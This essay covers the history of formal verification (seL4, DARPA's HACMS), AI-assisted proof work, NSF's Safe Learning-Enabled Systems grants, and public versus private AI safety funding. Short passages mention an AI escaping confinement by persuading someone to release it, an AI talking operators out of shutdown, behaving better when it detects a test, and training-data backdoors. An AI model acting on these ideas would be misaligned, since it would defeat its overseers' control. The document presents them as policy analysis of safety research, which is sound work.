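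Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has worked with seL4 for ten years and has helped build products on it. The Air Force Research Laboratory has used it in satellite software, and the engineering company ABB has tried it for equipment that protects power grids. Yet the organizers of one panel at the seL4 Foundation's conference describe a deadlock similar to the vicious circle of the 1980s: investors are waiting for a market, the market depends on regulators requiring verification, and regulators are waiting for the technology to mature.

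A European standard for secure operating systems may help to break it. June Andronick of the seL4 Foundation proposed adding formal verification to the draft, and the drafters accepted all three of her contributions. If the text survives, sellers of verified systems will be able to use their proofs as evidence that they comply. The law behind the standard takes full effect in December 2027. Andronick would gain from the change because her company works on seL4.

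### NSF's role

In 2016 NSF began DeepSpec, a five-year, $10 million project at Princeton, Yale, MIT and the University of Pennsylvania. The researchers wanted specifications that would let separate proofs be combined. If one team proves that a compiler meets its specification, and another team uses exactly the same specification to prove a program correct, the two proofs together cover the compiled program. A later NSF program, Formal Methods in the Field, pairs verification researchers with specialists in other areas of computing, who know which problems are worth the effort.

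Basic research and training produced nothing as striking as an unhackable helicopter, but DARPA needed both. Fisher and colleagues write that the existence of seL4 and CompCert was crucial to the decision to fund HACMS. Public research institutes in Australia and France had supported those projects for years beforehand. HACMS also needed people who could write proofs, and a 2006 estimate put the number of formal-methods experts worldwide below 5,000.

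Some of what the program needed came from research unrelated to secure kernels. Many questions about software can be answered by checking whether any combination of yes-or-no values satisfies a long logical formula. In 2011 Daniel Le Berre and colleagues took a decade of competition-winning solvers for this problem and ran them on the same computer. The best solver from 2002 took about 1,000 seconds to solve 80 test problems, and the best from 2011 took 40 seconds. Steady support for basic computer science made this improvement more likely, though no funder in 1972 could have planned for it.

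### When AI writes the proofs

DARPA's main verification program today aims to make verification possible without experts. DARPA's *PROVERS* describes a 42-month effort to build tools that ordinary software engineers can use, based partly on an earlier project that used AI to write and repair proofs. The seL4 research group is taking part, and Trustworthy Systems' *Industrial Scale Proof Engineering for Critical Trustworthy Applications (INSPECTA)* lists two earlier DARPA projects the group worked on. US funding has therefore supported seL4 for years, though it began after the hardest part of the work was done.

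One team in the program tested an AI coding agent on the temperature controls of an infant incubator. Tahat, Hardin and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Natural Language Requirements to Verified Implementations for Model-Based Systems Engineering*, report that the agent worked for over half an hour without finishing any part of the specification. They then gave it reusable rules drawn from a worked example, along with software that checked its work and returned errors for it to fix. The agent then turned the English requirements into more than 40 formal ones. In another test, it repaired and verified the program's code in under 20 minutes. The worked example was the same incubator, and the successful demonstration used a newer AI model, so the improvement may not be due entirely to the rules.

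AI has also become much better at the proofs behind seL4. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) describes a small model that proved about 52 percent of 660 seL4 theorems, up from a previous best of 27 percent. The system in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026), which suggests one step at a time and uses conventional tools to repair bad steps, proved 77.6 percent of another set. People had already decided what each theorem should state, which was a large part of the original work.

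New proofs are a better test of how much time AI saves. Lean (2026), the project behind a widely used proof checker, describes in a June presentation how Ilya Sergey used Anthropic's Claude to verify part of a programming language for financial contracts. The 39,000-line proof took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI, so the work went four or five times faster. Claude handled routine cases and repairs, but the new proof strategies still needed human insight.

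Other experiments have needed even less human labor. For *lf-lean*, the software company Theorem Labs had AI models translate 1,276 statements from a standard textbook on computer-checked proof into another proof language and prove the translations faithful. The models did 97 percent of them unaided. The company estimates that people would have needed more than two and a half years to do the same work. Syme (2026) reports in *Lean Squad* that AI agents proved over 1,200 theorems about three existing programs and found real bugs in a drone's autopilot.

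Syme's agents also wrote the specifications, but somebody still has to check that a specification describes what people want. In the example of the larger of two numbers, an AI system that left out the second condition could produce a valid proof about a useless program. As proofs become easier to produce, more of the remaining work will be deciding what to prove.

### Early research on safe learning machines

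HACMS dealt with software that engineers had written by hand. In 2014 Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the AI safety nonprofit MIRI, asked Fisher how to verify a machine that learns. She suggested leaving the intelligent part unverified and having a small, verified monitor switch control to a simple backup whenever that part was about to leave a safe range of behavior. The Little Bird's software for staying inside a permitted area followed a similar idea.

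Muehlhauser also asked whether research on what machines can do was outpacing research on making them safe. Fisher said that this was generally true of security, because people don't ask how to secure a capability until somebody has shown it is possible. She added that security is a "cost center", which discourages investment. She didn't know how to compare spending on each and doubted that the totals would be very informative.

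Government laboratories supported some research on safe learning machines long before NSF had an AI safety program. Around 2000 Diana Spears, then at the Naval Research Laboratory, studied what she called "Asimovian adaptive agents", after Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. She imagined a lander on Mars with several rovers that adjust their plans as conditions change. One safety rule was that a rover must never deliver data while the lander is transmitting. Spears would first prove that the original plan obeyed the rule. When a rover learned something and changed one step, her method rechecked only that step and the parts that depended on it.

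For some kinds of learning, Spears proved that a safe plan would always stay safe, so nobody had to check it again. For others, partial checking was up to half a billion times faster than checking the whole plan again, even on a plan much smaller than a real rover would use. Muehlhauser's interview with Spears traces later work to NASA's Ames Research Center, SRI and the University of Southern California. From 2006 to 2008 she worked on a DARPA project about keeping aircraft apart. She called safe adaptation "low-hanging fruit" and said that DARPA and other agencies had told her they wanted to fund it.

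Spears's account is evidence against any claim that the government ignored the safety of learning machines. But the plans she verified were very different from a modern neural network. They were diagrams with a limited number of states connected by arrows, such as an arrow from "transmitting data" to "receiving data". Spears found that formal methods were hard to scale to complicated problems, and she came to prefer checking a system's behavior while it runs. She had also sat on the 2009 AAAI panel, and by 2014 she thought that machines' autonomy was already outpacing their safety.

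### How far the comparison with AI safety goes

MIRI thought its own research was still needed alongside this work. In *MIRI's New Technical Research Agenda*, Soares (2015) argued that formal verification for near-future AI already received significant funding, while hardly anyone outside MIRI studied how to get advanced systems to accept correction or learn what people value. MIRI considered it impractical to write those values directly into a system's goals.

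The record mostly supports this division. DARPA, NASA and the military paid for verification, and Spears found agencies interested in machines that learn and have clear safety rules. MIRI had no comparable public support. But verification was well funded only by comparison with the neglected problems MIRI worked on. Fisher, who was spending DARPA's money on verification, thought the market invested too little in security.

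The agenda also compared MIRI's theoretical work to Butler Lampson's toy models of covert channels, which it said came two decades before anyone saw such channels in the wild. MacKenzie and Pottinger's history weakens this precedent. Lampson was describing a problem in existing computers that defense specialists already knew about when he published in 1973, and designers of secure kernels spent the rest of that decade trying to limit it.

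The most important difference is that AI safety lacks a specification. "A user without clearance must not read this file" is a rule that a computer can check. Even so, the Bell–LaPadula rules needed exceptions for printers, did not cover every leak and suited email poorly. Banks found the rules largely irrelevant because they cared more about people altering records than reading them. Experts had this much trouble defining "secure" for a shared computer, so a complete specification of human values looks hopeless.

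Even everyday rules are hard to make precise. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *The Great Security Update*, Amazon sells a service that translates documents such as staff handbooks into formal rules and checks an AI system's answers against them. The translation leaves gray areas that don't arise when engineers verify ordinary code, and a staff handbook is far simpler than everything people care about.

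Some safety questions can be specified only in part. Engineers could specify that pressing an off switch cuts power to the computer within one second, and they could verify the hardware and software involved. They could not specify that the AI system must never talk its operators out of pressing the switch, because nobody has precisely defined the difference between manipulation and good advice. Fisher's monitor has the same limitation. It works well when engineers can draw the danger on a map, as they could for the helicopter, but much less well when the harm could come from persuasion.

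Neural networks raise a further difficulty. Fisher and colleagues advise against verifying existing code, because it is much easier to design a program and its proof together. But the inner workings of a large AI model are billions of numbers produced by training rather than designed, and researchers are still trying to find out what those numbers do.

HACMS is more directly useful for keeping an AI system confined, one of the aims in the government's 2016 plan for AI research. The red team had complete control of one compartment and still couldn't get out, and developers could run an AI system they don't trust in a similar compartment. A verified kernel would close off many of the technical escape routes, but it would not help against an AI system that persuades someone to release it, or one that does harm with the network access its owners gave it.

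Public funders have begun to make this connection. ARIA (2026) issued a call for cybersecurity research under its Safeguarded AI program and cited HACMS as proof that formal methods work in practice. DARPA invited proposals for high-assurance AI that combines machine learning with explicit rules (Military and Aerospace Electronics, *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program*).

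### Time, steady money and buyers

A funder in 1972 who expected a verified kernel within ten years would have been disappointed. By 1982 the Air Force's program had ended, SRI's operating system was only "potentially" secure, and the Defense Department was about to cancel a secure communications network after a court fight over the meaning of "formal specification". A reviewer could reasonably have called the field a failure at that point. NSF should therefore be careful about judging long-term safety research by what a single three-year grant produces.

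The same history is discouraging for anyone who expects very capable AI soon. If Paul Christiano is right to fear an AI takeover by 2029, research that takes 37 years to produce results would come too late. But part of the delay came from slow computers and a shortage of experts, and AI that writes proofs reduces both problems. This can help long-term safety researchers when their work involves mathematics, but it will help them less with the earlier task of deciding what a safe system is.

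The field survived partly because it had several funders. DARPA and the National Security Agency continued after the Air Force stopped, and the Australian and French governments paid for the results that later persuaded DARPA to start HACMS. A field that depends on one agency or one rich donor lacks this protection. Intermittent funding is especially hard on work like the seL4 proof, where the team spent nine person-years on tools and methods in addition to their work on the proof.

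However, research money could not create buyers. A method that made an AI system safer but slower, or that took five years to certify, would face the same kind of market as SCOMP, which sold fewer than 30 units. NSF can pay someone to invent such a method, but the agencies that buy AI systems would have to require it, and in the 1980s agencies waived their own security requirements when a cheaper product was available.

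## What NSF bought when it funded AI safety

NSF funded proofs about ordinary software for years before it offered grants specifically for the safety of systems that learn. In February 2023, three months after ChatGPT came out, it opened the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (SLES) program. A learning-enabled system includes machine learning, like a car that uses a neural network to spot pedestrians. NSF's two private partners were Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, the foundation that supplied most of the money Open Philanthropy gave away.

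People who argued about NSF and AI safety had to guess how the agency would spend a safety budget until SLES provided the first direct evidence.

### What applicants had to promise

NSF's 2023 call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, asked for research leading to systems "in which safety is ensured with high levels of confidence", but didn't put a number on that confidence. It accepted that it may not be possible to check a learning system on every input, and said that guarantees would often have to rest on test data generated systematically from realistic but suitably pessimistic conditions.

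Suppose a team sends a delivery robot on 3,000 simulated trips, picked at random from a range of bad weather and heavy traffic, and it never hits anyone. If the true collision rate were 1 in 1,000 trips, the chance of 3,000 trips without a collision would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5 percent. The team can therefore claim with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. But the claim holds only if real trips resemble the simulated ones. It fails if the simulation left out ice, or if the system can recognize a test and behaves better during one, which is a central worry about highly capable AI.

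Every proposal needed four labeled sections, and NSF returned any proposal that lacked one without reviewing it:

- *Components*: which parts of the system learn, and why they suit it.
- *Rationale*: what safety means for the whole system, in plain language, and why it matters there.
- *Safety Plan*: the conditions under which the guarantee holds, and a technique for measuring how far the system meets it.
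- *Validation*: how simulations, prototypes and trials on real systems, including small-scale ones, would confirm the guarantee.

Reviewers judged these sections in addition to NSF's two usual criteria.

NSF had a broad idea of safety. It wanted systems that cope with rare extreme events, unfamiliar settings and human mistakes. It also counted "competently achieving unintended objectives" as a failure, which fairly describes what long-term safety researchers fear. And it invited methods for inspecting a trained model's internal logic to find behavior that outside tests would miss.

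NSF ruled out research on defending systems against attackers. It also ruled out projects that would make a system safer only by making it more accurate. For example, a team could not get a grant for a slightly better image classifier by arguing that it would reduce car crashes. This second rule is a sensible way to keep researchers from relabeling ordinary accuracy work as safety research.

The professor who wanted to study how people could correct an AI system's goals needed $750,000, and the smaller SLES grants, called Foundation projects, paid up to $800,000 over three years. The subject fits the phrase about unintended objectives, and small simulated agents could have counted as a small-scale system. The Safety Plan would have been a problem, because NSF wanted methods that apply to state-of-the-art systems and rigorous evidence for any claim of safety. The professor could have offered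 such evidence about the small agents but not about the far more capable system that motivated the project.

The larger grants, called Synergy projects, paid up to $1.5 million over four years. NSF required every Synergy proposal to include an experiment on an actual learning-enabled system and returned those that didn't, which excluded purely theoretical projects on future machines.

### Who paid and who chose

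NSF planned to spend $20 million, half in fiscal 2023 and half in 2024. It expected to make about nine awards a year, up to five small and four large, which would total $10 million if each were the maximum size. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $5 million, a quarter of the planned total, for NSF to pass on to researchers. Open Philanthropy categorized the grant under potential risks from advanced AI.

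The private partners had little formal power over who won grants. NSF ran the review and made the decisions. The partners could observe and read proposals, panel summaries and reviews with the reviewers' names removed. They would later receive information from grantees' progress reports. Their employees could not take part in any proposal, even as unpaid collaborators. If Open Philanthropy shaped the program, it probably did so through the wording of the call.

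First-round applications were due May 26, 2023. NSF chose 11 projects, two more than it had planned, at an average of just under $1 million each. At least one began on October 1, four months after the deadline. That is the start date for Arizona State University's $750,000 share of *Safe Distributional-Reinforcement-Learning-Enabled Systems*, a project with Michigan and Ohio State.

The second deadline was in January 2024, and at least five more awards followed between August and October. The largest known award was $1,499,417, just under the $1.5 million limit, for the University of New Hampshire's *Learning Safe Policy from Human Demonstrations to Support Robot-Assisted Aging-in-Place*, a project on robots that help older people at home. The others went to Illinois, Georgia Tech, Purdue and Delaware. Delaware's project shares the SLES program's name and its leader attended the program's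 2025 meeting, so it seems to be an SLES award. NSF had planned on about nine awards, so there may be others in this round.

### Sixteen awards by subject

Some of these projects could go in more than one row, so the table sorts each by its main subject.

| Main subject | First round | Second round (known awards) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots, drones and other control systems | 4 | 1 | 5 |
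| Self-driving vehicles | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Language models and other generative AI | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Formal verification | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Detecting unfamiliar data | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 11 | 5 | 16 |

At least ten of the 16 are about machines that move or run physical equipment. Researchers at Virginia Tech and Berkeley study power systems under rare and unexpected events. Researchers at Virginia generate unusual but realistic traffic scenarios that make self-driving software fail, then improve the software so it doesn't fail that way again. CPS-VO, a website for researchers who combine computing with physical machinery, lists a Purdue project to test and repair the many software modules inside a self-driving car.

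The reinforcement learning projects study systems that learn by trial and error. These systems usually try to get the best average result, which can hide rare disasters. A drone might choose a ten-minute route that ends in a crash once in a thousand flights over a safe route that takes twelve minutes. The joint project at Michigan, Arizona State and Ohio State uses a "distributional" method, which estimates the whole range of possible results, so the drone could take the risk of a crash into account.

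In the verification project, researchers at Nebraska and Augusta want to assess the safety of self-driving systems in two ways. Augusta University's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems* describes one method that gives a yes-or-no answer and another that gives a numerical measure of safety. An engineer could learn whether a car might leave its lane and how likely that is.

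Only one of the 16 projects, Harvard's "A Theoretical Lens on Generative AI Safety: Near and Long Term", has a title that refers to anything beyond the systems of its day. In its summary, NSF promises mathematical assurance that AI systems will not stray from their intended behavior, but its example is ChatGPT. A project at UCLA and Illinois lists alignment with human values among its goals, along with preventing discrimination and building public trust. At most one project, then, meets the strict definition of long-term AI safety. Short public summaries can leave out a researcher's larger ambitions, but an applicant who wanted to work on far more capable systems would have had little reason to hide it from a program that carried Open Philanthropy's name.

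### A robot on a slippery floor

Nikolai Matni and George Pappas of the University of Pennsylvania won one of the first grants, with colleagues at Berkeley. They planned to keep a four-legged robot safe on a search-and-rescue mission (Mallon 2023, *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants*).

The researchers start with "known unknowns", predictable problems whose timing is unknown. The robot trains in many randomly varied environments, including the worst ones the researchers can think of. Once deployed, it encounters "unknown unknowns", the subject of Tom Dietterich's 2015 grant. The researchers want it to detect when it is outside its experience, balance caution against the value of learning more, and collect data for the next round of training.

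They also want a theory of which data matter. A robot learns little about safety from walking on dry, flat ground all day, but a lot from one slip on a patch of oil. If the researchers could measure that difference precisely, they could train a safe robot with much less data.

Matni says he is "okay with losing a few robots" along the way. That is reasonable for robots, and most engineering has improved by similar means. But the plan depends on surviving failures and learning from them, and long-term safety researchers worry mainly about failures that people could not undo. The part of the project about noticing unfamiliar situations would still be useful where failures are irreversible.

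### A car that is right for the right reasons

The Delaware team, led by Xi Peng, wants to keep self-driving cars safe when the learned model guesses badly in unusual traffic, the chips develop faults, or the operating system delivers a decision too late. Weisong Shi, who works on the vehicles, credits the grant to his test site, which has three autonomous cars and a private 5G network, according to the Computing Community Consortium's *CCC Council Member Weisong Shi Awarded Two NSF Grants for Autonomous Research* (2024).

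The Deep-REAL lab's page on the project, *Safe Learning-enable System for Autonomous Vehicle*, lists five papers from 2024 and 2025. Only one, on judging risk in context, is plainly about driving. The other four are about getting AI models to produce explanations of how they interpret images, and one of those is about tumors.

The main idea in these papers is that a model should be right for the right reasons. A model might label a photograph "boat" because it shows water, and would then miss a boat on a trailer. The team wrote more than 4,000 distinct reasons covering all 1,000 categories in ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs. It used them to train models to give both correct answers and correct reasons, and released the data and software.

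The grant is about a year old and has already produced work at leading conferences. That work is also relevant to long-term safety, though the project's title doesn't suggest it. The professor with the goal-correction proposal worries about a system that behaves well in training for the wrong reasons, and the Delaware team studies a simple version of that problem. Their version is much easier because a person can list the features of a boat, while nobody can yet write a similar list for the motives of an advanced AI system.

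### A chatbot that contradicts itself

Han Zhao and Tong Zhang of the University of Illinois received $800,000 to work on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Adams (2024) reports in *Improving the safety of LLM foundation models* that the two researchers consider a model unsafe if it gives false information, answers the same request inconsistently, or produces something harmful. Developers often rely on people to label such answers, which is slow, and the labelers disagree with one another.

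Zhao and Zhang want measures that a computer can calculate from the model's output. They plan to use optimal transport, a branch of mathematics that measures how far apart two collections are by the least change needed to turn one into the other. If a model's answers to the same medical question are far apart, a user should be suspicious. They would also compare answers with documents from the internet. When a model does badly, they could retrain it if its developers have released it in full, or rephrase their requests if not.

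Such measures should catch a confused model. A model that told the same lie every time would pass the consistency test, and only the comparison with documents could expose it. There would be no documents to compare for a scientific discovery that no one had written up yet, which is the case scalable oversight researchers care about most.

Of the three projects described here, this one concerns the kind of AI system that has since advanced the most. Zhao and Zhang called the safety of language models "an important long-term research topic" and said they planned to ask NSF for more money when the first grant ran out. They seem to have used "long-term" to mean that the work would take a long time.

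### Do these grants count as long-term safety work?

Some people in the AI safety field don't accept a sharp distinction between the safety of present systems and that of much more capable ones. By their standard, most of the first-round projects look potentially relevant. NSF's rules allowed partners only to observe the evaluation, so the argument that Open Philanthropy would hardly have picked many irrelevant projects fails.

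The better argument is that several SLES projects use methods resembling ideas that long-term researchers had already proposed. Princeton's project monitors a robot continuously and steps in when it is about to do something unsafe. Illinois and South Carolina are developing "Data-enabled Simplex". A Simplex design has a trusted backup controller, much like the one Kathleen Fisher suggested for learning machines in 2014. New Hampshire's robots learn from people's demonstrations. In 2016, the Future of Humanity Institute named learning what people want by watching them as one of four topics ready for funding.

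The resemblance is limited because nearly all of these projects treat danger as something in the environment. Ice, fog, sensor faults and careless pedestrians are hard to predict, but they don't study the safety system and look for a way around it, as a highly capable AI system with the wrong goals might. NSF widened this gap by excluding research on attackers, since people who study attacks are the ones used to thinking about an intelligent opponent. NSF probably meant to avoid duplicating its cybersecurity grants, and the exclusion did not clearly forbid work on a system that deceives its own operators, but none of the 16 summaries describes such work.

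SLES therefore funded ordinary safety research. A good part of it could help with the long-term problem, but almost none of it started from that problem. People who think advanced AI will fail in much the same ways as today's robots and chatbots, only on a larger scale, should be fairly happy with how the $5 million was spent, but little of it went to work that addresses the concerns of people who expect AI to outwit its operators.

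### New research or old research?

The commenter Larks correctly predicted in 2022 that NSF money would go to academics in neighboring fields. Alur and colleagues write that most SLES investigators come from control theory, formal methods, or the study of computers that run physical machinery.

Other details also suggest continuity. Georgia Tech's grant went to Kyriakos Vamvoudakis, an aerospace engineer who combines control theory with reinforcement learning. Georgia Tech's *AE Professor’s Research Aims to Improve Decision-Making in Artificial Intelligence* describes the grant alongside an Army project and a corporate gift for closely related work. The public abstract, in CPS-VO's *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches*, repeats a sentence from NSF's call, changing only "high-stakes" to "complex". Tucker reports that Naira Hovakimyan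 of Illinois has a research partner in South Carolina who is a former member of her lab. Two of the Delaware papers appeared at conferences in the fall and winter of 2024, so soon after the award that the team must have started the research before the money arrived.

None of this is damning, because applicants copy a call's language to show that they fit it, and professors build on what they know. Larks mainly feared that researchers would relabel other work as safety research, which doesn't describe most of these grantees. A control theorist who proves that a drone will stay inside a safe region, for example, was already working on safety. NSF had asked for precise guarantees about whole systems, and these were the researchers who knew how to provide them.

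The evidence is worse for the prediction that grants would draw new people into the subject. About 80 people attended the February 2025 meeting in Philadelphia where SLES grantees discussed their results. Apart from NSF staff and one NASA scientist, nearly all came from universities. Two came from companies, IBM and the software firm Galois. The report lists no participants from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, or from safety nonprofits such as MIRI or METR. Two years after Open Philanthropy and NSF began working together, the researchers they had each been funding were still mostly separate groups.

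Testing whether the grants changed what researchers worked on would require comparing papers from before and after 2023, both for grantees and for applicants who narrowly missed a grant. The second group is necessary because many academics moved toward AI safety in those years without an SLES award.

### How the program ended

NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* page now marks the program as archived and gives no reason. The program probably ended as planned, since NSF had announced only two rounds. HigherGov's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* lists an archive date of February 15, 2024, exactly 30 days after the last deadline. That was months before NSF made the second-round awards and almost a year before the Trump administration took office. Nothing suggests that anyone canceled the program, but NSF didn't renew it.

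The people who ran SLES were interested in continuing it. ASSET Center's *NSF Workshop on the Science of Safe AI*, the notice for the Philadelphia meeting, says one purpose was to broaden the scope of SLES. The organizers invited specialists in language models and machine learning theory to help. All four program officers who had been in charge of SLES had a part in the event.

The participants began with the old problem of definitions. They found no single concise meaning of "safety", and sorted the ones in use into three groups:

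- *Safety of the system's state*: a car never exceeds the speed limit, or a drone never hits the ceiling.
- *Safety against adversaries*: the system keeps working when somebody tries to make it fail.
- *Safety for people*: the system can explain what it will do and where its limits are, so that people can rely on it.

SLES had dealt mostly with the state of the system and had excluded adversaries. One of the workshop's four discussion groups covered attacks and defenses. The group worried that an attacker could alter training data so that a robot misbehaves on a secret signal, and that AI agents could persuade one another to make mistakes. It wanted more research on the inner workings of language models. It also asked whether the long reasoning that models such as DeepSeek-R1 do before answering makes them easier or harder to attack.

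Alur and colleagues recommended a federal research program focused on AI safety that would bring these communities together. NSF has not announced a direct successor to SLES. The nearest replacement is AI Forge, which covers attacks, control and interpretability but offers one year of funding, compared with three or four under SLES. A professor who wants to spend several years proving results about safe learning must again compete in NSF's general programs.

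### TRAILS and the National Deep Inference Fabric

NSF has also funded AI safety in a looser sense through the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society (TRAILS), one of its National AI Research Institutes. The University of Maryland leads it, with George Washington, Morgan State and Cornell. NSF and NIST gave it $20 million, as much as NSF planned to spend on all of SLES.

TRAILS is closer to the partnership between computing and social science that Tom Dietterich wanted in 2014. Its members include lawyers, psychologists and experts in public policy. In August 2026 it gave just over $515,000 to five new projects, in grants of $40,000 to $160,000 (Ventsias, 2026). One team will study why people react differently to the same AI failure and which explanations restore their trust. Another will study how local governments turn broad principles about AI into daily practice. A third will analyze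 the language people use when they talk about trusting AI, and a fourth will design a course for public health workers. The fifth project, on drones that make safer predictions in cities, is the only one that would have fit in SLES.

This research could matter for advanced AI, since people will decide when to rely on such systems and when to switch them off. But trust is useful only if the system is trustworthy, and TRAILS mostly studies how people and institutions respond to AI. Other researchers have to find out whether a more capable system is safe.

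David Bau's group at Northeastern University began building the National Deep Inference Fabric in 2024 with about $9 million from NSF. The Fabric runs large public models on shared machines for researchers who couldn't afford to run them alone. Researchers send in experiments over the internet and can read or change the numbers inside a model while it computes an answer.

SLES had invited research on the internal logic of trained models, but most of its grantees worked on other things. The Fabric costs less than the planned budget for either round of SLES, and people can use it without being picked by an NSF panel. It is also less tied to the systems of a particular year. A researcher who thinks she has found the part of a model that produces deception can repeat the experiment on larger, more capable models as they come out, to see whether her method still works.

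## Would federal grants add much to private money?

Private funding for AI safety has grown quickly and now far exceeds NSF's own program. NSF planned to spend $20 million on SLES over two years. Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, committed more than 17 times that amount in August 2026 alone. Oliver Habryka's 2022 claim that money was plentiful is therefore easier to defend now. But donors may not fund every kind of research, or be willing to fund it at universities.

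### Who spends what

The funder Coefficient Giving reports in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and field-building, which includes training new researchers. In September 2026 it was on track to pass $1 billion for the year.

Figures for other donors are less certain. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on November 1, compiles them from public statements, grant lists and some private messages. Manifund runs a website for small grants and appears on its own list.

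Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropies have also provided more than $10 million to a shared AI Safety Fund since late 2023, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The fund chose its latest 11 grantees, four of them universities, from over 100 proposals.

| Funder | What the figure covers | 2025 | 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
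| Coefficient Giving | Commitments to technical safety, security and field-building | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected | Coefficient Giving |
| OpenAI Foundation | "AI resilience", including defenses against biological and cyber threats | None | $250 million (estimate) | Manifund |
| Longview Philanthropy | Money it directs for other donors | $60 million | $200 million (target) | Manifund |
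| Macroscopic | AI safety; the 2026 figure covers all its causes | $30 million | Up to $100 million | Manifund |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Mostly grants to reduce extreme risks from AI | $35 million | $64 million | Manifund |
| Schmidt Sciences | AI safety research | $10 million | $20 million | Manifund |
| AI Safety Fund | Latest set of grants | Over $5 million | None announced | Frontier Model Forum |
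| AI Forge | Whole budget, period not stated | None | $40 million | Department of War |
| NSF | All research in its AI area, by fiscal year | $549 million (estimate) | $412 million (request) | NSTC |

Manifund's list of 13 funders adds up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. The real totals are lower because some money is counted twice, for example when Coefficient gives to a group that makes its own grants. Manifund also credits Coefficient with $409 million in 2025, more than Coefficient's own figure, because it counts everything from two funds, one of which covers other catastrophic risks. Commitments also exceed spending. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, for example, is to receive more than $70 million from Coefficient over two years.

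A fair count of federal money is much smaller. If AI Forge spent its whole $40 million in one year, adding $4 million for a year of TRAILS and all $9 million for the National Deep Inference Fabric would bring the total to $53 million, about a twentieth of what Coefficient expects to commit in 2026. This leaves out CAISI, military research and ordinary NSF grants that deal with safety, and nobody publishes a total for those. But even $200 million would be only a fifth of Coefficient's figure.

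The commenter Larks doubted that NSF would ever spend $170 million a year on AI safety. Federal grants on that scale would have roughly matched what Coefficient, the field's largest donor, committed for 2024. In 2026 they would equal about a sixth of Coefficient's funding.

The biggest unknown is how much AI companies spend on safety research in their own laboratories. This spending has no standard measure, because the same training can make a chatbot both safer and easier to sell. The AI Safety Fund is a poor guide to it, since the fund covers only what the companies give to outsiders.

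Whether this private money is plentiful also depends on the comparison. Coefficient Giving points out that philanthropists spent roughly $9 billion to $15 billion on reducing climate risk in 2023. But Coefficient is trying to recruit more donors, so it has a reason to choose a comparison that makes AI safety look underfunded.

### Britain and Canada

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, runs the Alignment Project, a research fund of over £27 million that combines public, corporate and charitable money. Manifund lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business among the backers, along with Schmidt Sciences and other philanthropies. The fund is nearly as large as AI Forge, though Britain's economy is about an eighth the size of America's.

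ARIA, the British agency that Kathleen Fisher now runs, works more like DARPA. It set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a program to develop mathematical guarantees about the behavior of advanced AI systems. Many NSF panels would probably have called the program speculative. In 2026 ARIA also joined Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences and others in offering up to $10 million in total for one- or two-year research projects on the safety of AI agents that interact with one another.

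Canada opened an AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with a budget of C$50 million over five years. Part of that money reaches university researchers through CIFAR, a Canadian research organization. The budget averages C$10 million a year, which is less than NSF planned to spend on SLES in either of the program's two years, but Canada has about an eighth of the US population.

None of these programs is large compared with Coefficient's budget, but they show that a government can support research on long-term questions directly and that companies will contribute to a public program. In October 2026, for example, the chipmaker NVIDIA promised British researchers $250 million worth of computing over five years for work on safe and secure AI agents. That averages $50 million a year, more than AI Forge's total announced budget.

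### What a university grant cannot buy

NSF's ordinary grants pay mostly for students, who can do useful mathematics with just a laptop, but experiments on large models need engineers and a lot of computing. The small company that organizes the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants has been advertising for software engineers at $250,000 to $350,000, so one engineer could cost more than a typical NSF computing grant pays in a year.

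Coefficient Giving encourages the groups it supports to ask for bigger computing budgets and competitive salaries. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving. The same sum would pay for nearly 350 three-year NSF grants of median size. Resolution can build one large team with the money, while 350 professors would try many more ideas, mostly on a small scale.

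Access to the most advanced models is harder to get, because it requires the companies' permission as well as money. Anthropic gave METR's researchers access, but a professor can't simply buy that kind of access with a grant.

The National AI Research Resource, which NSF started as a pilot in January 2024, provides some of the computing power that researchers lack. They apply for time on federal supercomputers, or for cloud credits, data and models that companies have contributed. They still need a grant to pay their students. Those who use credits for commercial models also face the limited access that AI Forge teams may face.

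In August 2026, NSF announced another $100 million for state and regional AI infrastructure hubs, which will give researchers, students and teachers more access to computing. The hubs are for AI-enabled science in every field, so safety researchers will have to share them with chemists and astronomers.

Public money may help private money most by funding shared equipment. Schmidt Sciences is now running an interpretability competition with David Bau and the NSF-funded National Deep Inference Fabric. A donor could have built similar equipment, but probably had less reason to, since much of the benefit goes to researchers the donor doesn't support.

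### How dependable NSF has been

Someone planning a five-year doctorate needs to know the funding will last. On April 30, 2025, NSF staff received an email telling them to "stop awarding all funding actions until further notice", according to Scientific American's *National Science Foundation Halts Funding Indefinitely*. The freeze also covered yearly payments on existing grants. By late May the administration had canceled more than 1,600 active grants worth about $1.5 billion, according to EHN's *NSF grant funding falls by half as Trump administration slashes science budgets*. Most of the canceled grants were in science education and diversity, so they probably included few AI safety projects.

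NSF also made fewer new awards. AAU, an association of leading research universities, reports that NSF made about 8,650 in fiscal 2025, the fewest since 1985, down from an average of about 11,380 from 2021 to 2024. *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds* (Quinn, 2026) reports that NSF had made 6,200 awards by mid-September 2026, with two weeks of the fiscal year left, compared with 8,600 at the same point in 2025.

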